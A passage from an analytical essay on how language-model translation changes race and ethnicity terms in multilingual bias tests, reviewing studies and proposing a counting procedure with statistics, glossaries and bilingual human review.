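All of these projects needed people who knew both languages well, and such people are expensive to hire and sometimes hard to find. A language model can translate a whole test set in minutes, but if it changes the race terms, the test no longer measures the bias it is labeled as measuring.

If a model translated "White people" in the chess pair as "Europeans", the pair would compare two groups that overlap. The results would still appear under "race", so someone who read only the score wouldn't know that the groups had changed. Wrong group names have already reached one published test, in the Swahili sentences that Zhang, Njuguna and Feng took from Google Translate.

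If the same model translates a test and then takes it, an association between "White" and Europe could change the wording of a question and then influence the answer. A model that softens insults as it translates would take a milder test than its users realize. Translation errors could also make a model look more biased than it is, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming that machine-translated tests are always too lenient.

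*Mind the Language Gap* (Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) describes MLA-BiTe, a system that uses a language model to translate tests for bias. It is for people such as human resources staff who need to test a model in languages they don't speak. The system starts from an existing library of more than 300 prompts on racism, sexism and other kinds of discrimination. Many are templates with placeholders, such as "Are {GENDER1} better than {GENDER2}?" The translating model leaves the placeholders unchanged, and the program inserts the groups' names afterwards.

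A model can't turn "White" into "European" if the word isn't in the text it translates, so this design removes much of the circular problem. That seems to be a side effect, since the team gives other reasons for the design. Translating one template is cheaper than translating every combination of groups, and it keeps the wording the same for all of them. Someone still has to supply the group names in each language, and a bad name would spoil every question that used it. Inserted names can also break the grammar. In English, a template that expects a singular noun could produce "Is a men better than a women?", and the problem is worse in languages where adjectives have to agree with the group's name.

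To check the translations, Buscemi and colleagues sampled 61 test cases that had human versions in English, Spanish and Catalan, and had four models translate them in every direction. They compared the results with the human versions for similarity of meaning, measured with vectors, and for the number of short word sequences they shared. The models performed about equally well. The team chose GPT-4o for the main experiment partly because it had the best average and partly because it returned a usable translation every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 90.4% of cases. If a model fails mainly on the most offensive sentences, using it as the translator would remove the hardest questions from the test.

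This check measured the general quality of the translations. It couldn't reveal a wrong name for a group, because the program hadn't yet inserted the names into the templates. It also didn't cover French, German or Luxembourgish, the other three languages in the main experiment.

That gap matters for the main finding that models showed more bias in languages with less training text, and most of all in Luxembourgish. Poor translations into Luxembourgish could produce the same pattern, since a model is more likely to fail an unclear question. GPT-4o's result in Catalan was the second best of any model in any language, and the team acknowledges that GPT-4o may have benefited from answering questions it had translated itself. Repeating the experiment with a different model as translator would test this. If the new translator's own results improved and GPT-4o's fell, the benefit would come from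 translating.

The racism scores need extra caution. Nearly half of the racism templates (46 of 98) asked for answers in a fixed format, which the models didn't always follow. The team discarded answers its program couldn't read, so different models may have been scored on different questions.

### Comparable scores or relevant groups

To test whether training a model to avoid stereotypes in English also works in Dutch, a company needs to ask the same questions about the same groups in both languages. Questions about African Americans are also useful in Dutch, because models can carry stereotypes from one language into another, as Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues found. But a good score on those questions doesn't measure how the model describes Dutch people of Moroccan descent.

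Comparing scores across languages becomes risky once translators replace the groups in a test. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* reports that English models are more biased than Dutch ones. The two English models scored 61.45 and 65.14 overall, and the two Dutch models of the same type both scored 54.82. The paper attributes the gap to training data and culture, which may be partly right, but the models were also scored on different tests, because some of the American race pairs had become nationality pairs in the Dutch version.

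Comparing models on the same Dutch sentences avoids this difficulty. On race, the Dutch chat model GEITje chose the stereotyped sentence as more likely 86% of the time, compared with 57% for Mistral-7B, the model it was built from. But the prompt printed in the paper always puts the stereotyped sentence first. A model that tends to pick the first option would score high in every category, as GEITje does, with scores from 79% to 89%. Swapping the order of the sentences could rule this out.

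One compromise is to test only stereotypes that several societies share. According to Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, an earlier multilingual version of BBQ did this for speakers of Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. This approach works well for age and disability, where almost every American template also suited Spain. For race, only four templates suited Spain with their groups unchanged, and adding more countries would probably reduce that number. An average over two or three templates would be too unstable to rank languages.

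A better solution is to choose the groups for each society and label every item as kept, changed or new, as the Spanish team did. Researchers can then calculate one score from the items that match across countries and another from the full local test. The first score will often rest on very few race items, but readers will be able to see how many there are.

The two aims largely stop conflicting when the languages are spoken in the same society. The Spanish and Catalan versions of BBQ contain the same stories about the same groups, so a difference between their scores can't come from a different choice of groups. A Spanish test for Mexico would need many different groups, even though it would share a language with the test for Spain. Luxembourg would suit this approach because Luxembourgish, French and German are all in official use there. A team could work with residents to choose the groups,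 have speakers of each language agree on the groups' names, and only then let a model translate the rest.

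## Detecting, counting and reducing substitutions across languages

Nobody appears to have published a method for counting how often a model replaces one race term with another in translation. The closest methods track first names as text is translated into another language and back, search translations into English for racial words that a human translator didn't use, and count how many features of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English remain after a model edits a text.

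### First names on a round trip

In *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether translation programs garble some groups' first names more than others'. From New York City's 2019 birth records, they picked 934 names that parents in one group chose far more often than other parents did. They put each name into 16 English sentences, such as "Pleased to meet you ___". Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and the open OPUS-MT models each translated every sentence into Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, and from each language back into English, making 179,328 round trips.

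A name counted as correct only if the translation kept exactly the same letters and capitals. The team used a regression to separate the effect of the group from the effects of the sentence, the language and the program. The results imply that about 80% of White boys' names were translated correctly, compared with 73% of Hispanic girls' names and 70% of Black girls' names. The error rate was therefore about 50% higher for Black girls' names than for White boys' names (30% compared with 20%). The paper says it was about 41% higher, but 41% is the drop in the odds of a correct translation (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

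The programs have changed a great deal since 2023, but the design is still useful because it keeps the sentence fixed and changes only the item under test. The scoring rule would need to change for race terms, because a name should normally come back unchanged, while a race term can come back in a different but acceptable form. Requiring an exact match would count "Romani" for "Roma" or "white" for "White" as an error. It would also accept "Caucasian" even if the intermediate Russian translation had described the patient as a woman from the Caucasus.

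### Word lists and similarity scores

*Translation Tangles*, the system presented in *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, combines word lists, a similarity score and a model acting as judge. The team tested open models on 12 language pairs in both directions but searched for bias only in translations into English, so the system couldn't detect "White" becoming *evropeika* ("European woman") in Russian.

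The software first compares each machine translation with a human translation of the same text. It marks a pair as suspicious if a word from its lists appears in only one of them, or if the machine translation adds the name of a person, place or nationality. Because this rule checks each word separately, it would detect a change from "white" to "european", even though both words are on the list of racial terms.

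The system then converts both versions into vectors and keeps the flag only if their cosine similarity is below 0.75. This step could easily discard a changed race term, because an otherwise correct translation will closely resemble the human version. In one of the paper's examples, "church" became "temple" in a translation from Russian, along with several smaller changes, and the pair scored 0.747. If the rest of the sentence had matched slightly better, the system would have discarded the flag. The team chose 0.75 because a higher cut-off added few flags. That may be reasonable for the news stories and other texts the team used, where a listed word probably tended to change along with much else.

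In the last step, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the translation in each flagged pair is biased. It confirmed 928 of 1,902 flags overall, but only nine of the 66 about race. Its instructions were to look for bias, not to check whether the two versions put a person in the same group, and a judge could reasonably consider the word "European" unbiased.

Human reviewers then checked 1,439 pairs. They found bias in 313 of the 1,145 pairs that the first two steps had flagged, or 27%. The sample overrepresented flags that Gemini had confirmed, and weighting the results to match the full set lowers the figure to about 20%. The reviewers found no bias in the 294 unflagged pairs, so the paper reports that the software missed nothing. With a sample of that size, however, the software could still have missed bias in about one in a hundred unflagged pairs.

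*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) also shows that similarity scores can miss a small but important change. In its example, two long sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98.

Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, tested error detection on 1,850 examples, each with an English sentence, a correct Greek translation and a version with one error. The best of five vector models scored the correct version higher 89.3% of the time. COMETKiwi, a program trained specifically to rate translations, did so 94.5% of the time. This task was easier than finding errors in practice because the programs only had to rank two versions, whereas a system with a cut-off has to classify a translation as right or wrong from a single score.

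*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 1,031 pairs and found that every scoring program tested had blind spots. One of its eight types of error changed a person's title, for example from "duke" to "king". This closely resembles changing a race term, because one word puts a person in a different category and the sentence still reads well.

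Race terms may be even harder to detect than names. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025) looked at German and French sentences that differed from the original by one word. Replacing a proper noun lowered embedding similarity more than replacing any other kind of word. "White" and "Black" are usually adjectives, so replacing them may lower it less.

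### The Identity Erasure Rate

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) measured how often models remove regional expressions when they edit English. For example, a model might change an Indian office worker's "Kindly do the needful" to "Please complete the task". The team listed 108 such expressions from Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and collected 1,490 texts, including some in American English for comparison. Five small open models edited each text under three instructions, producing 22,350 outputs.

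If a text contains *M* markers before editing and *m* afterwards, the Identity Erasure Rate is (*M* − *m*) / *M*. A text that goes from three markers to one has a rate of 0.67. The companion measure, the Semantic Preservation Score, is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and edited texts.

The average erasure rate was 10.26%, but another table in the paper shows that the models removed 53.1% of all markers when asked to make a text more professional. The gap probably arises because the average counts texts with no markers as zeros. According to the paper, such texts were left out, yet its averages cover all 1,490 texts, which had only 624 markers in total. The 53.1% figure is more useful for understanding what happens to a marker. A count of race terms could go wrong in the same way if it included sentences that never mentioned race.

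Choosing a model by its score for similarity in meaning would have selected the one that erased the most markers. Mistral-7B had the highest similarity of the five models, at 0.857, and the highest erasure rate, at 20.5%. Qwen3-8B had the lowest of both, at 0.589 and 3.5%.

The formula needs some changes before it can count substitutions of race terms. If "white", "European" and "Caucasian" are all on the list and the model replaces one with another, the sentence has one listed word before and one after, so its erasure rate is zero. If only "white" is on the list, replacing it gives a rate of 1, the same as deleting it. For translation, the formula would also need a list of accepted terms in the target language.

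### A procedure for counting

A better count starts with matched sentences, which are identical except for the racial or ethnic term. For example, "The patient is a(n) ___ woman" can take "White", "Black", "Asian" or "Roma". If the model changes one term much more often than another, the rest of the English sentence can't be the reason. As the WeChat case showed, the set needs unflattering sentences as well as neutral ones. It should also include versions with an ordinary adjective, such as "tall". If the model drops "tall" as often as it drops "Black", it may be dropping adjectives in general.

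Researchers can take test sentences from existing bias tests or write new ones, as long as speakers of the language check that they sound natural. They should record the model's version and the exact instruction, and have the model translate each sentence several times.

Next, they need a list of accepted equivalents for each language, drawn up with people whom the terms describe. For a Russian translation of "a White woman", the scoring might look like this:

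| Russian output | Score |
|---|---|
| *belaya zhenshchina* | Kept |
| *zhenshchina evropeiskoi vneshnosti* ("of European appearance") | Kept in a physical description; otherwise the judges decide |
| *evropeika* ("European woman") | Geographic substitution |
| *kavkazskaya zhenshchina* ("woman from the Caucasus") | Geographic substitution |
| *zhenshchina evropeoidnoi rasy* ("of the Caucasoid race") | Obsolete category |
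| *zhenshchina* ("woman") | Omission |

In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), a study of translation between Portuguese and an Indigenous language of the Amazon, the team fixed its list of accepted terms before running its terminology experiments and counted a listed synonym as correct. This is a good precedent. Fixing the list in advance stops researchers from accepting a term, perhaps unintentionally, because it makes a favoured model look better.

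That study also accepted words that only resembled the listed form. The developers of macht.sprache. noted that this can confuse different words. "Austrian", for example, looks a lot like "Australian", so listing the inflected forms is safer.

The researchers then have to find the word that translates the race term. If they search the whole output, a correct translation of "The White woman showed her European passport" could be wrongly counted as a substitution because it contains a word for "European". They could also miss an omission in "The White doctor wore a white coat", where a translation can drop the doctor's race and still contain a word for "white". Word alignment software links each source word to the words that translate it, so the researchers can check how the race term itself was translated. The software makes mistakes, particularly when a translation rearranges a sentence,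 so a person should check every case where it finds no match.

At least two bilingual judges should read the source and the translation side by side, without knowing which model produced the translation. They should decide only whether the translated term puts the person in the same group and is an acceptable name for that group. Quinjica and colleagues found that narrow questions like this took annotators less effort than rating whole translations, but their two annotators agreed on only 67% of cases, with a kappa of 0.58. Race terms could easily produce as much disagreement, so researchers should publish the judges' separate answers as well as the final decision.

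A language model could sort the outputs before the human judges see them, but it shouldn't replace the judges. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of translation in 29 languages, cites research showing that model judges are inconsistent across languages, especially in languages with little training text.

### An invented example

Suppose a team translates 200 sentences containing "White" into one language, along with the same 200 sentences with "Black" in its place. The numbers in this example are invented.

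| Source term | Kept | "European" | "Caucasian" | Other replacement | Omitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 120 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Black | 180 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 200 |

The substitution rate for "White" is (50 + 20) / 200, or 35%, and for "Black" it is 14 / 200, or 7%. The gap is 28 percentage points.

A different set of 400 sentences would give a somewhat different gap. To estimate how different, let *p* and *q* be the two rates and *n* the number of sentences for each term. The standard error of the gap is

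√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*] = √[(0.35 × 0.65)/200 + (0.07 × 0.93)/200] ≈ 0.038

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 20 to 36 points. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. With the same rates but only 50 sentences per term, the interval would be about 13 to 43 points.

The formula treats the two sets as unrelated, although they share the same 200 sentences. If the model replaced "White" in every sentence where it replaced "Black", using the pairing in the calculation would narrow the interval to about 22 to 34. If it never replaced both in the same sentence, the interval would stay at about 20 to 36. A more serious problem arises if the 200 sentences are small variations on, say, ten patterns. A model may treat all 20 versions of a pattern alike, which would give the team much less evidence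 than 200 unrelated sentences would. Resampling whole patterns instead of single sentences when calculating the interval would account for this.

Omission rates are closer than substitution rates, at 5% for "White" and 3% for "Black". The interval for the 2-point gap runs from about −2 to 6, so these data don't show that the model drops "White" more often. If the team had added omissions to substitutions, it would have reported 40% for "White" and 10% for "Black", and readers couldn't have seen that nearly all of the difference came from substitutions.

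The type of replacement matters when fixing the problem. In this example, the model wrote "European" in 25% of the "White" sentences and "Caucasian" in 10%. A medical journal might object to both terms, while a police force in Australia would accept "Caucasian".

Disagreement between judges can change the result more than sampling error does. Suppose 20 of the 50 "European" translations use a phrase like "of European appearance", which one judge accepts and another rejects. Accepting these translations lowers the substitution rate for "White" from 35% to 25% and shrinks the gap to 18 points. The team should report both figures. Similarly, if the team accepts "of European appearance" in its Russian list but rejects *de type européen* in its French list, a lower rate in Russian may come from the lists rather than the model.

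### Why a round trip can't locate the error

A team without bilingual judges can translate everything back into English and count the changed terms there, but the count won't show which translation changed them. The Russian round trips of the White patient showed that a change could come from either one.

Let *f* be the share of race terms that the model changes on the way out. Let *r* be the share of those changed terms that it turns back into the original on the way home, and *b* the share of correctly translated terms that it spoils on the way home. The share of sentences that come back with a different race term is

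*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*b*

The team sees only this total. If it is 35%, any of the following could be true, along with many other combinations:

| Changed on the way out (*f*) | Restored on the way back (*r*) | Spoiled on the way back (*b*) | Different on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 0% | Does not arise | 35% | 35% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 35% |

Every translation in the second row was correct, but half of those in the third were wrong, and back-translation hid some of the errors. Back-translation could plausibly restore the original term when the same model translates in both directions, since a model that translates "White" as *evropeika* may also translate *evropeika* as "White".

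Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge this limit but describe their error rates as a lower bound. The rates are a lower bound on the share of round trips with at least one mistake, but not on mistakes in the outward translation, as the second row shows.

*INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of farm machinery manuals, summarises earlier research with similar results. One study found that a bad translation of "tit for tat" could become perfect English when translated back, and that scores for the outward translation barely correlated with scores for the round trip. Later measures based on meaning compared whole systems better but were still weak for single sentences.

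*M-GATE* uses round-trip translation because model judges compare two English sentences more reliably than they assess text in other languages. It acknowledges that its scores mix the quality of the two directions. That may be acceptable for ranking many models in many languages, but someone has to read the Russian to decide whether a Russian patient leaflet describes a White woman correctly.

With a few hours of a bilingual reader's time, a team can measure each translation direction separately. The reader scores the model's Russian sentences, which gives *f*. The team also has the model translate correct, human-written Russian sentences into English, which gives *b*. Round trips are useful for choosing which sentences the reader checks first, but sentences that come back unchanged also need spot checks.

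### Telling the model to keep the term

The simplest remedy is an instruction. Navneet and colleagues compared three:

| Instruction | Average erasure rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Make the text more professional and grammatical | 11.6% | – |
| Improve clarity and grammar | 9.3% | −19% |
| The same, while preserving cultural voice and regional expressions | 8.2% | −29% |

Asking for preservation cut erasure by 29%, with no loss in the similarity score. But about two-thirds of that reduction also appeared with the second instruction, which didn't mention preservation, so much of the benefit came from no longer asking for "professional" English. The difference between the first and third instructions was small compared with the variation between texts (Cohen's *d* of 0.13, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect).

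If the 29% reduction carried over to the invented example, the substitution rate for "White" would fall from 35% to about 25%, leaving 50 wrong translations out of 200. There is no strong reason to expect the same figure, since the study tested editing in English and expressions such as "kindly". An instruction about race terms can also be much more specific than one about "cultural voice", because it can name the term, give the accepted translation and forbid replacing it with a place of origin. Recent models may well follow such an instruction more reliably than the study's five small models followed theirs, but someone would have to test this.

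The study also shows that counting surviving words can mislead. For Mistral-7B, the share of cases that the team calls "false preservation" rose from 8% to 23% under the third instruction. In these cases the model kept a word such as "kindly" but changed the sentence around it so that the word no longer carried the same respect. Similarly, a model told to preserve "people of color" might translate it literally into German as *farbige Menschen*, which doesn't carry the same respect as the English term.

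Navneet and colleagues also tried two technical methods. Forcing the model to copy the marked words reduced erasure by 47% in a trial on 200 texts. Generating five versions and choosing the one with the best balance of similarity and retained markers reduced it by 31%. In translation, the word has to appear in another language, so the developer would need to specify the target term instead of having the model copy the original.

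### Glossaries

A glossary lists terms with their required translations. In *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026), supplying a glossary raised the share of exactly matching terms from 70–74% to 78–90% on one test set and from 78–80% to 85–89% on another. The paper concludes that the programs often already had the correct term but didn't always use it without guidance. Translating "White" into Russian seems to be such a case, since any capable model has learned the word *belaya*.

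The best systems now follow glossaries almost as consistently as people do. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) reports results from an annual competition in which systems translated whole documents from English into Polish and from Spanish into Basque. The top system used the required terms 95.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translations. Results can be much worse in a difficult field. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) cites a study by Di Natale and colleagues of legal translation from Italian into the German of South Tyrol, in which the best model used the supplied terms only 64.5% of the time. It also cites cases in which models used a common translation instead of the one in the glossary, which could happen with "White" if a model usually translates it as "European".

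Developers can train models to resist such habits. Liao and Melero compared two sets of training examples of the same size, both with glossaries of required terms. When the glossaries contained terms the model would have used anyway, the trained model used the required terms 78.7% of the time. When each example included at least one term the model had got wrong by itself, the rate was 89.9%. The gain was largest for translation into Russian (15.7 points), even though none of the glossary examples were in Russian. For race terms, the useful training examples would be sentences in which the model had written "European" for "White", rather than those it already translated correctly.

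A glossary can also cause errors, because most entries have no context. An entry for "black" might lead a model to use a word for a race when translating "black coat", and an entry for "Caucasian" can fit only one of the word's two senses. Each entry therefore needs a note on its meaning, like the one that Tan and colleagues gave their human translators, and the model has to follow the note as well as the term.

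Later editing can undo a correct term. Liao and Melero had their model revise its weaker sentences and scored the revisions with COMETKiwi. The glossary gave the same Polish term for "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a sentence that mentioned both had to repeat it. A smoother version with an unapproved synonym scored 0.13 higher. The team therefore accepted a revision only if it raised the score and didn't reduce the use of required terms. *It Takes Two* (2025) reports that letting a model handle terms flexibly often gave better overall quality than strict enforcement. The smoother sentence may be better in a car manual, but a text that distinguishes "Black" from "African American" shouldn't lose that distinction for style. Anyone who polishes translations automatically should therefore reject revisions that reduce the use of required race terms.

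### Human review

People still follow expert terminology better than models do in at least some fields. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (Gebeşçe, Safa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 3,300 pairs of English and Turkish scientific sentences, with 10,157 expert-checked pairs of terms. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) reports that a small model trained for the task corrected whole translations better than GPT-5.2 did, but that models remained well behind human experts.

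Reviewers need the source beside the translation, because they can't tell that *evropeika* is wrong from the Russian alone or from a word list like the one in macht.sprache. Users who can't read the target language sometimes rely on back-translation, with mixed results. *INVAR-Agri* cites a study of 52 users in which back-translations raised users' confidence but didn't improve their translations. In another study, with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did.

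A program can reduce the number of translations that a reviewer has to read. It can look for an accepted equivalent where the alignment software locates the translated term, and send the sentence to the reviewer if it doesn't find one. In the invented example, it would send 80 of the "White" sentences and 20 of the "Black" ones, so the reviewer would read 100 translations instead of 400. Sometimes the reviewer will find an acceptable term that is missing from the list of equivalents and can add it.

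The program would pass any translation that uses a listed term, even if the list is out of date or was wrong from the start. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the sentences it passes. For names such as *Cyganie* or *kushi*, at least one reviewer should belong to the group being named.
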